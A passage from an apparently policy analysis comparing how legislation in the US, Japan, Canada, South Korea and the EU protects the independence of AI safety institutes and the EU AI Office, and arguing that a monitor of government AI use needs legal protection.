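The under secretary could also reduce the number of companies that face the FRONTIER Act's strictest duties. These duties apply to developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The under secretary may raise these thresholds by regulation but may not lower them. The under secretary must consult the public before making a regulation, and must publish the reasons for the conclusion reached after each review of the thresholds. Companies and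 campaigners could challenge a regulation in court. These safeguards make a politically motivated decision easier to spot and contest, but the under secretary would still depend on the Secretary for the job.

The same text is much stricter about independence from industry. To get a licence to assess frontier developers, an organisation must show that it is independent of the AI industry and disclose its funding sources, and it can lose the licence if that independence is compromised. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, the July bill also requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, to report every year on whether the assessors remain independent of the industry. Nobody is similarly tasked with checking whether the under secretary remains independent of the Secretary.

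Trahan has since revised FRONTIER without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues call her version the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Like MONITOR, it relies on licensed private organisations to test models.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. Companies would find a licence requirement hard to ignore, but whoever controls the licensing official would also control which companies may sell their models.

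SAFE AI is the only one of the three that assigns major new powers to CAISI by name. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the plan on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. The Secretary would decide whether to block a release. The Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months.

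There is a good case for letting the Secretary make the final decision, because an order to withhold a product worth billions of dollars should come from someone who answers to the President and to Congress. But the Secretary would also oversee the people who produce the evidence. At present, a Secretary who pressured CAISI could at most change a piece of advice. If a bad test result could stop a release, companies would have far more reason to lobby the Secretary about the test, and the testers would need more protection from the Secretary.

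#### The exception for government

In the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Both texts exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. The regulator would therefore have no mandate to examine a government agency's lawful use of a frontier model, however dangerous. Unlawful use would fall within the definition, but a Commerce Department official would first have to conclude that another part of the administration was breaking the law.

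This is the clearest sign that neither text would create a monitor of government AI power. However, a separate section of the Great American AI Act draft would have the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office, identify risks and obstacles relating to AI and federal agencies. The Government Accountability Office is a more promising place for such a task than the Commerce Department because the Comptroller General works for Congress.

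### Progress in Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. LegiScan's record of the original FRONTIER bill, *US HB9925* (2026), lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. SAFE AI was still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

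The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills, and Democrats, who wrote much of the December legislation, take control of Congress in January. They will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers. His signature will be particularly hard to get for any clause that protects CAISI from the Secretary, because he would be agreeing to limit his own appointee.

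### The difference between codification and independence

The Minority Business Development Agency, another Commerce Department body, shows how codification can help protect an agency. President Nixon set up its predecessor by executive order in 1969, and the agency had no statute of its own until Congress codified it in 2021. In March 2025 Trump ordered officials to reduce it to the minimum the law required, and the department removed nearly all of its staff. A group of states sued, and in May 2025 a federal judge ordered the administration to reverse the cuts. The judge could do this because Congress had given the agency duties that its remaining staff were too few to carry out. The families in *Lincoln v. Vigil* had no such statute to rely on. Even with one, the agency lost weeks of work, and many of its employees had to wait for a court to act.

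Codification does much less to protect a body's judgment. Congress required NIST's framework for managing AI risks by statute in 2020, and NIST published it in January 2023. In July 2025 the AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The 2020 act guaranteed a framework but left the White House free to direct its content. A codified CAISI would have the same weakness, because a statute that requires evaluations does not stop a Secretary from telling the director which results to emphasise.

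Congress has written stronger protection for another technical body inside a department. The Energy Information Administration, part of the Energy Department, produces official energy statistics and forecasts. Under the Department of Energy Organization Act of 1977, its head does not need approval from anyone else in the department to collect or analyse information, or from any other federal official for the substance of a statistical or forecasting report before publishing it. The protection is incomplete, because the President can still dismiss the head. But the Secretary of Energy has no legal right to change a forecast, and a two-sentence clause in any of the CAISI bills could protect test results in the same way.

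## The Japanese and Canadian institutes, which depend on host bodies

Like AISI, the Japanese and Canadian institutes are not legal persons and rely on a host body to employ their staff and sign their contracts. The Japanese institute has its secretariat inside a public agency that ministers supervise but do not run. The Canadian institute belongs to a ministry but does much of its research through two outside organisations. These outside bodies have some legal protection from ministers, but the institutes themselves have none.

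The institutes' lack of legal personality affects who signs their agreements. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute lists on its website a memorandum with Australia on AI safety, but the parties are the two countries' industry departments. The Japanese institute signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in its own name in October 2025, but such memoranda are usually statements of intent. The institute's host would have to sign any enforceable contract with Anthropic, such as one to protect the company's trade secrets.

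### Japan's "virtual organization"

The Japanese institute began with an instruction from Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in December 2023. It opened two months later without a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public agency that works on cybersecurity and runs the national IT examinations. The economy ministry and the Digital Agency have jurisdiction over IPA.

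A leaflet from the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists 12 ministries and agencies that take part in the institute, including the Defence Ministry and the National Police Agency. Five related organisations also do: IPA itself, the National Institute of Informatics, and the research agencies RIKEN, AIST and NICT. A council led by the Cabinet Office deals with government policy for the institute, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses its projects.

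The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) describes the institute as a "virtual organization" whose many layers of governance make it hard to act quickly. According to the report, the institute carries out its studies on the basis of "policies and directives" from the Cabinet Office and the ministries.

Japan's institute takes directives from 12 ministries, but the Cabinet Office's draft plan for strengthening it, *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), describes it as a neutral "public third-party body". That description fits its position towards AI companies, but not its position towards the government. Its director, Akiko Murakami, has some independence from the government because she is also group chief data officer of the insurance company Sompo, so her career does not depend on ministers. However, that job ties her to an industry that uses AI.

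### What an incorporated administrative agency is

IPA is an incorporated administrative agency, a legal form that Japan created around the turn of the century to move practical work out of ministries. Each agency is a legal person with its own statute, and a general act of 1999 sets out how ministers control them.

The minister in charge of an agency of IPA's type sets its medium-term objectives, which last three to five years. The agency writes a plan to meet them, which the minister must approve, and the minister evaluates the agency's results every year. The minister also appoints the agency's head, who manages the staff and daily work.

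The 1999 act requires ministers to give due consideration to an agency's autonomy. Before changing its objectives, they must hear the opinion of an expert committee and consult the Finance Minister. They can order an agency such as IPA to correct its conduct if it breaks the law, commits misconduct, or is managed so poorly that it clearly harms the public interest. An embarrassing test result is not a ground for such an order. Only the Diet can dissolve an agency.

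These rules affected a proposed reform in 2026. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *ＡＩセーフティ・インスティテュート（ＡＩＳＩ）の機能強化に係る緊急提言* (2025) had proposed in December 2025 that the Cabinet Office share responsibility for the institute's work with the existing ministries. It also proposed letting the institute hire experts on its own authority and pay them more than civil servants. The Cabinet Office replied in its April 2026 draft that sharing responsibility would require a change in the law. The institute's leaflet of July 2026 still named only the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. By contrast, Burnham moved Britain's AISI to a new department within days of taking office.

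But the law that slowed the Japanese government down protects IPA, and the institute benefits only incidentally. The government could probably build a second testing team in the Cabinet Office, which is already responsible for AI policy by law, and let the team at IPA shrink.

### The AI Promotion Act does not name the institute

Japan's general law on AI, which the Diet passed in May 2025, did not change the institute's legal position. The text, in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), has 28 articles and none of them mentions the institute. The act gives tasks to "the national government" instead:

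- Article 13 requires guidelines for the appropriate development and use of AI.
- Article 16 requires the government to collect information, analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, and give guidance and advice on the basis of what it learns.
- Article 17 requires it to promote international cooperation and help write international norms.

The Japanese institute writes guides to testing, represents Japan in the international network of AI institutes, and plans to give technical support to Article 16 investigations into matters such as deepfakes and copyright infringement. But the government could assign this work to another body and still comply with the act.

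Other clauses strengthen the cabinet's position. The act creates a headquarters for AI strategy, which the Prime Minister chairs and all other ministers belong to. The headquarters may ask the head of any incorporated administrative agency, including IPA, for documents, opinions and explanations, but the institute has no corresponding right to documents from ministries. The act also directs the government to respect researchers' independence when its AI measures involve universities, but has no such clause for researchers in a public agency.

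The act's demands on companies are light. Only one article is really addressed to them and there are no penalties, according to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026). But in November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed requiring providers of highly capable AI to take safety measures and report to the government, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The proposals, which like most of the British ones concern power over companies, would penalise companies that ignored a duty to report or an official order, and would cover foreign providers.

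### The plans to enlarge the institute

The institute had about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time. In December 2025 the Prime Minister, Sanae Takaichi, had told ministers to aim for 200, which is roughly AISI's size. In its first AI Basic Plan, adopted the same month, the cabinet promised to double the staff quickly. The Cabinet Office's April draft set targets of 60 in the 2026 financial year and 100 within about three years.

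The institute's role is also supposed to grow. The Cabinet Office said the institute had lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or evaluate models, had not checked models for hidden back doors, and had mostly written guides for companies. Under the draft, the institute would test frontier models for dangerous misuse, collect reports of AI incidents, and advise the government on voluntary guidelines and binding rules.

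The government's staffing plan could make the institute less independent. The Cabinet Office asked ministries to lend it officials for one or two years, and the draft lists 13 posts. Three of the officials would handle matters such as planning, accounts, personnel and the institute's internal rules. Secondment would let the institute grow quickly and spread knowledge of AI safety through the ministries. But an official who expects to return to the economy ministry next year has a reason not to offend it.

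All of these plans are executive decisions. The cabinet adopted a second Basic Plan in July 2026, seven months after the first, and can replace it in the same way. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) that a draft of the second plan stressed cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers on risks such as cyber-attacks.

### Canada's office and its two research routes

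François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, launched the Canadian institute in November 2024. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) placed it in his ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada ("the innovation ministry"), where a dedicated office oversees the research agenda and works with foreign partners. The announcement mentioned a proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill was about regulating AI systems, and it lapsed in January 2025. The office therefore has much the same legal position as AISI. It has no statute of its own and sits within a ministry whose statute puts a minister in charge of managing and directing that ministry.

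The Canadian institute is distinctive mainly in how it commissions research. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note*, a briefing for the AI minister, describes two ways it does this.

The first is for government-directed projects, which the National Research Council carries out under a memorandum of understanding with the ministry. According to the briefing, there are 13 of them, on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The National Research Council, the federal government's main research organisation, is a separate corporation with its own act of Parliament, but it is an agent of the Crown, and the cabinet appoints its president and council. Both parties to the memorandum are part of the same government, so probably neither could enforce it in court.

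The second route is for research that investigators propose themselves. The ministry pays for it through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds scientists in Canada and abroad. CIFAR had announced ten small, high-risk projects by June 2025, and in November 2025 it launched two larger networks. One studies the problems that AI-generated content causes in the justice system, and the other studies how AI models handle dialects.

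The ministry's legal relationship with CIFAR is based on a contribution agreement. In Canadian practice, a contribution is a payment the government agrees to make if the recipient carries out a programme, accounts for the money and accepts audits. Such an agreement lets a minister set the purpose of the whole programme but does not make the minister the employer of anyone who works on it.

CIFAR's route is further removed from ministers than the National Research Council's. Most of the researchers work for universities, so no minister can instruct or discipline them, and they choose their own questions within the programme's themes. A minister who objected to a project would also have to confront CIFAR, which has its own board and a reputation to protect. The ministry helps define the projects that go through the National Research Council.

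The separation from the ministry is only partial, because the ministry's office still oversees the overall research agenda. CIFAR has also run much of Canada's national AI research strategy with federal money since 2017, so its managers may hesitate to disagree with the ministry over a single grant.

Canada reviewed its AI policy in 2026 but did not change this structure. The Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promised new money to expand the institute's capabilities, and "transparent evaluations" of AI models, but its passage on the institute does not mention a statute. In October, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026), a statement from the same ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, still used the institute's original name. Evan Solomon was by then minister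 for AI.

### If a minister dislikes a result

In either country, researchers could easily find a dangerous flaw in a model from a domestic company that the responsible minister has been promoting. In December 2025 Takaichi made her economy minister responsible both for helping to strengthen the Japanese institute and for supporting Japanese companies in developing AI models. Canada's strategy has a chapter on "Scaling Canadian Champions", and the Canadian institute has an agreement to work with Cohere, the country's best-known AI developer.

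| Where the research takes place | Who could stop the project | Who could end the wider arrangement | Main legal obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese institute's secretariat | IPA's head | IPA's head, or the government by a new executive decision | The 1999 act limits the orders that a minister can give IPA |
| Canadian ministry's own office | The minister | The minister | None specific to the institute |
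| National Research Council | Its president, or the ministry by withdrawing support | The ministry or the council | The council's statute protects the council, but not the project |
| University, with a CIFAR grant | CIFAR or the university, within the terms of the grant | The ministry, within the terms of the contribution agreement | Contract law, and the university's rules on academic freedom |

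In Japan, the minister could not lawfully order IPA to drop the project just because the result was unwelcome. He could try to change IPA's objectives, but that would take months and leave a public record. It would be much easier to telephone IPA's head, who could stop the work without giving a reason because no law protects the institute from its host. The head might refuse, but would need the same minister's support to be reappointed.

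The minister would have more trouble if one of the institute's partners had found the flaw. RIKEN and NICT are separate legal persons that answer to the education ministry and the communications ministry respectively. The economy minister has no authority over either, and their researchers could publish in their own names. The Cabinet Office complained in its April draft that the institute does not act as a command centre for these research bodies. This weakens coordination, but it also means that no single minister can silence all of them.

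A Canadian minister could stop an evaluation by the ministry's own office by instructing it to stop. The ministry could also withdraw its support from a project at the National Research Council, but the council's president would then have to decide whether to continue without it. Since 2017, many union agreements for Canadian federal scientists have included a right to speak publicly about their own research, a protection that AISI's staff lack. The unions won this right after complaints that Stephen Harper's government had kept scientists away from journalists. It would help a scientist describe a finding, but it would not keep the project going.

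With a CIFAR grant, the minister would have to act against the whole programme. Agreements of this kind normally let the government stop paying if the recipient breaks the conditions or if Parliament cuts the budget. An unwelcome finding is not one of these grounds, so CIFAR could sue if the ministry ended the agreement early because of one. The minister could instead let the agreement expire without renewing it, and a court would be unlikely to intervene, but the researchers would probably have published by then.

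However, the best-protected researchers are unlikely to do the most sensitive tests. The Canadian institute lists joint testing with foreign governments among its government-directed projects, and the National Research Council's work covers priorities such as cybersecurity. A university researcher with a CIFAR grant would not normally have access to classified information or to an unreleased model. CIFAR could also fund a professor to study how the government itself uses AI, but the grant would not oblige any ministry to hand over its records. Canada has given a right to obtain such records to the agency that reviews its intelligence services, which has its own statute.

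## The Korean institute and the EU AI Office, which are named in legislation

Legislation names both the Korean institute and the EU AI Office, but both laws leave most of the control with the executive. South Korea's AI Basic Act allows the science minister to have a safety institute but does not require one. The EU's AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the European Commission, so the Office's powers over companies legally belong to the Commission.

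### Article 12 of Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean institute began by executive decision, as AISI and CAISI did, and is older than the act that names it. In May 2024 the science minister said it would open at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), according to Daum's *Korea to establish AI safety institute at ETRI* (2024). That October, Asia Business Daily's *Government to Open AI Safety Research Institute in November* reported that a committee of ministers and private members had discussed the plans. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, dates the opening to November, a month before the National Assembly passed the act.

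The act took effect on 22 January 2026, and its Article 12 gives the institute a legal basis. Ministry of Justice Electronic Portal's *The Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence of the Republic of Korea* (2025), a Vietnamese summary, explains that the science minister may establish an institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI. It lists six tasks:

- defining and analysing risks to AI safety;
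- research on safety policy;
- research on standards and methods for assessing safety;
- research on safety technology and standardisation;
- international cooperation;
- support for the safe operation of AI systems.

The word "may" permits the minister to operate the institute but does not require it. A summary by the OECD (2026) and *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy*, a report from the American technology think tank ITIF, describe the act as establishing the institute, which overstates its effect. The preceding article, Article 11, lets the minister designate an AI Policy Center in much the same terms, and Lee found in July 2026 that the government had still not dealt with it. If the minister can leave the policy centre undesignated, the minister can presumably also close the safety institute without breaking the act. A Korean court would find no duty to keep the institute open, unlike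 the American judge who reversed the cuts at the Minority Business Development Agency.

Article 12 protects the institute's tasks somewhat better than its existence. A minister could remove risk analysis from the list of tasks only if the National Assembly amended the act, but could still assign two researchers to that task and twenty to international cooperation.

The article also permits the government to pay for the institute's running costs and projects, but does not require it to pay any minimum amount. Korean budget law requires a basis in statute before the state can make certain contributions to outside bodies, and this clause provides one.

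### The institute's place in ETRI

ETRI, a government-funded research institute best known for its work on telecommunications, is a legal person. The statute for institutes of its type provides for autonomy in research and management. The science ministry supervises the national research council that appoints ETRI's president. As in Japan, the law protects the host body, and the AI institute benefits only indirectly. ETRI's president could reassign the AI institute's staff. Article 12 does not make ETRI the host, so the minister could probably move the AI institute elsewhere without a vote of the legislature.

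Article 12 does not mention independence and has no rules about who appoints the director, how long they serve or who can dismiss them. The nearest provisions in the act concern other bodies. Article 9 covers when members of the national AI committee must withdraw from a decision, for example because of a conflict of interest, and Article 28 covers self-regulatory ethics committees in the private sector.

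The institute's work also ties it closely to the government. Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Policy* lists support for a subcommittee of the national AI committee, which the President chairs, and work on risks to national security. The institute also advises companies on matters such as foreign regulations and certification. Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* shows a director, a support section and three research sections, but no board between the director and the ministry.

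The ministry holds the legal power over companies. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, it can demand data, inspect premises, order a company to stop a breach and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The institute can study a dangerous system and help its developer make it safer, but it has to persuade the ministry to take any further action.

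The ministry has reasons to be cautious, because it promotes the AI industry as well as regulating it. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, argues that the ministry put both tasks into one act to win over both industry and campaigners, and that it wanted to extend its authority to a new field. Park had advised the ministry against copying the EU, so he is not neutral. But he documents how the ministry later used detailed rules to change whom the act's main duties protect, without asking the National Assembly to amend the act. A ministry that can change the act's effect in this way would have little trouble steering the institute, which the act barely protects.

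Park's article also offers a little evidence on the other side. The ministry's research grants helped pay for it, and he credits the country's commitment to free speech with letting him publish a critical analysis with its money. But he works for a university, and the institute's staff may not feel as free to publish criticism.

### The amendment of 2026 and the ITIF proposal

The National Assembly amended the act before it took effect. *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Shin & Kim, dates the vote to 30 December 2025. Some of the changes took effect on 22 January 2026 and the rest on 21 July.

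Digital Today reported that the amendment created a basis for an "AI institute", which appears to be separate from the safety institute. The headings of the original act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2025) and the amended act (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026) show that the amendment added two articles on research institutes, 22-2 and 22-3, to the chapter on developing the AI industry. The safety institute stayed in Article 12, and Digital Today mentions no change to that article.

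The amendment will probably increase the government's own use of AI. State bodies must now give priority consideration to AI products when they buy goods and services. Officials who buy or use such products must compensate their employer for losses only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The amendment does not require the institute to check how ministries use what they buy.

ITIF's proposal would fill part of this gap, though the think tank made it for a different reason. ITIF wants the National Assembly to drop the rule that bases developers' safety duties on how much computing power they used, which it considers a poor guide to risk. An amended Article 12 would instead authorise the institute to test AI systems after their release in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and incidents, and publish its findings.

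The act's list of high-impact uses includes the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations and some decisions by state agencies about public services. The institute could therefore test systems that the police and ministries use and publish the results, which is close to what a monitor of government AI power would do. But the act excludes AI that serves only national defence or security, and ITIF proposes nothing to stop the minister from directing the institute to test hospitals' and banks' systems instead.

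Legislators may soon have a chance to consider such changes. MLex's *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes* reported that the ministry had begun an early review of the act with industry, academics and civil society, and Park notes that the President's AI strategy council has called for amendments.

### The Commission decision that created the EU AI Office

The European Commission also created its office before the legislature had passed the AI Act. Its *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) took effect on 21 February 2024, about five months before the Act entered into force. The Commission can revise the decision without a vote of the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit.

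Article 1 makes the Office part of the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission department for digital policy. The Office follows the department's annual management plan and the Commission's internal procedures. Its officials came from the department's existing staff, and an EU spending programme covers its operating costs. Its position is similar to that of Britain's AISI, which is a directorate inside a ministry.

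The decision gives the Office two kinds of work that could conflict. It has to develop tests for general-purpose models, investigate possible breaches of the AI Act and prepare the Commission's decisions about them. It also has to help speed up the development and use of trustworthy AI and contribute to the EU's economic growth. According to the European Commission's *European AI Office*, the Office has more than 125 staff in six units. One unit works on AI safety, another works on regulation and compliance, and the other four cover robotics, innovation policy, AI for societal good, and health.

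Many regulators manage this kind of conflict reasonably well, and staff who work with start-ups may understand the industry better. But the same managers have to divide staff between helping companies and investigating them, and no law specifies how many must do each.

### What the AI Act adds

The AI Act mentions the AI Office dozens of times, but Article 3 defines it as "the Commission's function" of helping to implement the Act and supervise AI, and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. A company that receives a demand from the Office is therefore dealing with the Commission.

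Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots). The Commission must entrust this work to the AI Office, but the article leaves it free to organise itself. It could split the Office, rename it or attach it to another department, as long as somebody still did the work. The Korean act, by contrast, names the institute and lists its tasks but does not require anyone to run it.

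The Office's head is a Commission manager whom the Commission can move to another post in the interest of the service. EU staff rules forbid officials to take instructions from national governments or companies, but they do not protect the Office from pressure by its superiors in the Commission.

The AI Act protects the independence of some of the Office's advisers better than that of the Office itself. A scientific panel of independent experts can alert the Office to a model that may pose serious risks. Under Article 68, these experts may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission, about their work on the panel. However, the Commission selects the experts, and an alert allows but does not require it to act.

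### Powers over general-purpose models

No other institute in this comparison has such strong powers over companies. Under the AI Act, the Commission, working through the Office, can:

- demand documents and information from a model's provider (Article 91);
- evaluate the model, and demand access to it for that purpose, including to its source code (Article 92);
- request that the provider reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93);
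- fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to judge how firmly it will use them.

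In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments known as the AI omnibus, mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay its rules for high-risk systems. The proposal would also have made the Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI in very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities would otherwise supervise many of these systems. Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the omnibus on 7 May 2026. Any powers that move from national authorities to the Office go to the Commission under the definition in Article 3.

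### Independent authorities elsewhere in the AI Act

The AI Act sets stricter independence requirements for national authorities than for the AI Office. Article 70 requires every member state to designate authorities to enforce the Act on its territory. These authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and member states must give them adequate money, staff and equipment. The Act contains no equivalent sentence about the AI Office.

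A member state can formally satisfy Article 70 without giving its authority much protection. Italy's AI law of September 2025 designated two government agencies as its authorities, one for digital services and one for cybersecurity. The Prime Minister appoints and can dismiss the head of the cybersecurity agency. Article 70 does not prescribe fixed terms or reasons for dismissal, so whether such an authority is independent depends mostly on national law and how the government behaves.

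Article 74 sets stricter rules for supervising certain high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control and the courts. Member states must assign this work to their data protection authority or to another body that meets the same conditions. EU law requires such bodies to act with complete independence, and a government can dismiss their members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the post. EU legislators evidently thought that an authority needs more protection when it supervises the police than when it supervises companies. However, the Act does not apply to AI that serves only national security.

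The AI Act makes the European Data Protection Supervisor responsible for overseeing the AI systems that the EU's own institutions develop or use. This independent officer has long checked how EU bodies handle personal data. The Supervisor can fine an EU institution up to €1.5 million for a prohibited use of AI and up to €750,000 for other breaches. If the Commission used a high-risk system to select job applicants, for example, the Supervisor would check whether the system met the Act's requirements.

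| | EU AI Office | National authority under Article 70 | European Data Protection Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly supervises | Companies that provide general-purpose models | Companies and public bodies in one country | EU institutions |
| Rule on independence | None of its own | Independent, impartial and unbiased use of powers | Complete independence, with a ban on taking instructions |
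| Who appoints the head | The Commission | Depends on national law | Parliament and the Council together, from a list that the Commission draws up |
| Term | None guaranteed | Depends on national law | Five years, renewable once |
| Who can remove the head | The Commission | Depends on national law | The Court of Justice, at the request of Parliament, the Council or the Commission |

The Court of Justice can remove the Supervisor only for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions of the post. The Supervisor chooses and directs the office's staff and has a separate line in the EU budget.

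These protections have made a difference in practice. In March 2024 the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke data protection rules, and ordered it to stop certain data flows by December. The Commission challenged the decision in court, but it also changed its contract and settings, and in July 2025 the Supervisor concluded that it complied. The AI Office seems very unlikely to issue such an order to the Commission, because it is part of the Commission.

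In January 2022 the Supervisor ordered Europol, the EU's police agency, to delete personal data that it had kept for more than six months without establishing a link to crime. Five months later EU legislators changed the law so that Europol could keep much of the data. The Supervisor sued, but in 2023 the EU's General Court ruled his case inadmissible. The legislators had removed much of the effect of his decision without anyone dismissing him or telling him what to conclude.

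Appointments can also cause trouble. When Wiewiórowski's term as Supervisor ended in December 2024, Parliament favoured Bruno Gencarelli, a Commission official, while the member states' representatives preferred Wiewiórowski. He stayed in office because the law keeps a Supervisor in post until a successor takes over. This rule prevents a vacancy, but it leaves the incumbent working for months while Parliament and the member states decide whether to keep him.

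### The Meroni doctrine

One way to give the AI Office more independence would be to turn it into a separate EU agency. The EU has more than thirty agencies, each with its own legal personality, budget and director. The main legal obstacle is the Meroni doctrine, named after a 1958 judgment.

The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme that kept down the price of imported scrap. These bodies calculated what each steel company owed. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers whose use a court can check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounts to making policy. The Court reasoned that delegating such discretion would transfer responsibility to a body that the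 treaties do not provide for and upset the balance between the institutions.

The Court has since applied the doctrine more flexibly. In 2014 it let the EU's securities markets agency keep a power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The judges accepted that the agency had some discretion because the law confined it closely. The legislation specified when the agency could act, whom it had to consult and which factors it had to consider, and courts could review its decisions.

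The doctrine would probably allow an AI agency to test models and publish its findings. The agency could also demand documents if the legislation defined when and for what purpose. A power to order a company to withdraw a model would be harder to justify, because it requires weighing a danger that experts dispute against economic benefits. The EU could divide the work as it does with medicines. The European Medicines Agency evaluates a drug and gives a scientific opinion, and the Commission decides whether companies may sell it.

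A monitor that only measured and reported on EU institutions' use of AI would face even fewer difficulties, because it would not exercise the kind of discretion the doctrine restricts.

### Should the AI Office become an agency?

In its June 2023 negotiating position, the European Parliament proposed an AI Office that would be an independent EU body with legal personality. That office would mainly have coordinated and advised national authorities. The final Act moved enforcement against general-purpose models to the EU level and gave it to the Commission.

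Supporters of an agency can point to the Commission's many other interests. The Commission can fine American AI companies, but it also negotiates trade with the US government and wants those companies to invest in European data centres. In September 2025 Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed a competition fine against Google after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, so the objection apparently affected the timing more than the result. But a delay could matter in an AI case, because a company may release a dangerous model while commissioners argue about the diplomatic consequences.

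An agency would also be harder to reorganise. Parliament and the Council would have to pass one regulation to set it up and another to abolish it. The founding regulation could give its director a fixed term and a right to publish.

The first argument against a new agency is that the Commission already has the authority to impose large fines on companies, and decades of experience imposing them and defending them in court under competition law. A new agency might spend its first years recruiting staff and finding offices while AI continued to advance. If it had to send its recommendations to the Commission for a decision, companies could lobby the Commission at that stage. The American SAFE AI draft has the same weakness. Separating the evaluation from the decision would still help, because the Commission would have to explain any decision to overrule a published scientific opinion.

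EU agencies are also subject to political influence. Representatives of the member states usually dominate their management boards, and some of those governments have domestic AI companies to protect. The Commission, by contrast, has a duty under the EU treaties to be independent of national governments. Moving the Office out of the Commission could therefore reduce commissioners' influence over it but increase the influence of national governments, such as those of France and Germany.

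The EU could also protect the AI Office without moving it out of the Commission. The European Anti-Fraud Office is part of the Commission, but legislation forbids its director-general to take instructions from the Commission or anyone else about investigations. A director-general who believes that the Commission has threatened this independence can take the Commission to the Court of Justice. The Meroni doctrine does not prevent a similar clause for the AI Office's tests, because the Commission would still decide what to do about the results.

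## Why a monitor of government would need legal protection, and whether such protection works

EU legislators forbade the European Anti-Fraud Office to take instructions because it sometimes has to investigate the Commission, which employs its staff. A monitor of government AI power would always be in that position. The argument for protecting it by law has four premises:

1. The monitor will sometimes report facts that harm those in office.
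2. Those in office control the monitor's existence, staff, money, information and publications unless the law says otherwise.
3. They will sometimes use that control against the monitor, or the monitor will soften its findings because it expects them to.
4. Legal protection makes such interference rarer or more costly.

If all four are true, a protected monitor will report more honestly than an unprotected one. But a country might still decide against protection if protection would cut the monitor off from the officials it needs or leave it answerable to nobody.

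### Findings that harm those in office

Facts about how a government uses algorithms can seriously damage it politically. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. In July 2020, the country's data protection authority found that the tax authority had used people's nationality in an unlawful and discriminatory way. A parliamentary inquiry published its report in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned in January 2021.

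Most of a monitor's reports would be routine, and some would show that a ministry uses AI well. The first premise of the argument for legal protection requires only an occasional damaging report, such as one showing that political advisers can adjust the criteria an AI system uses to pick companies for tax inspections.

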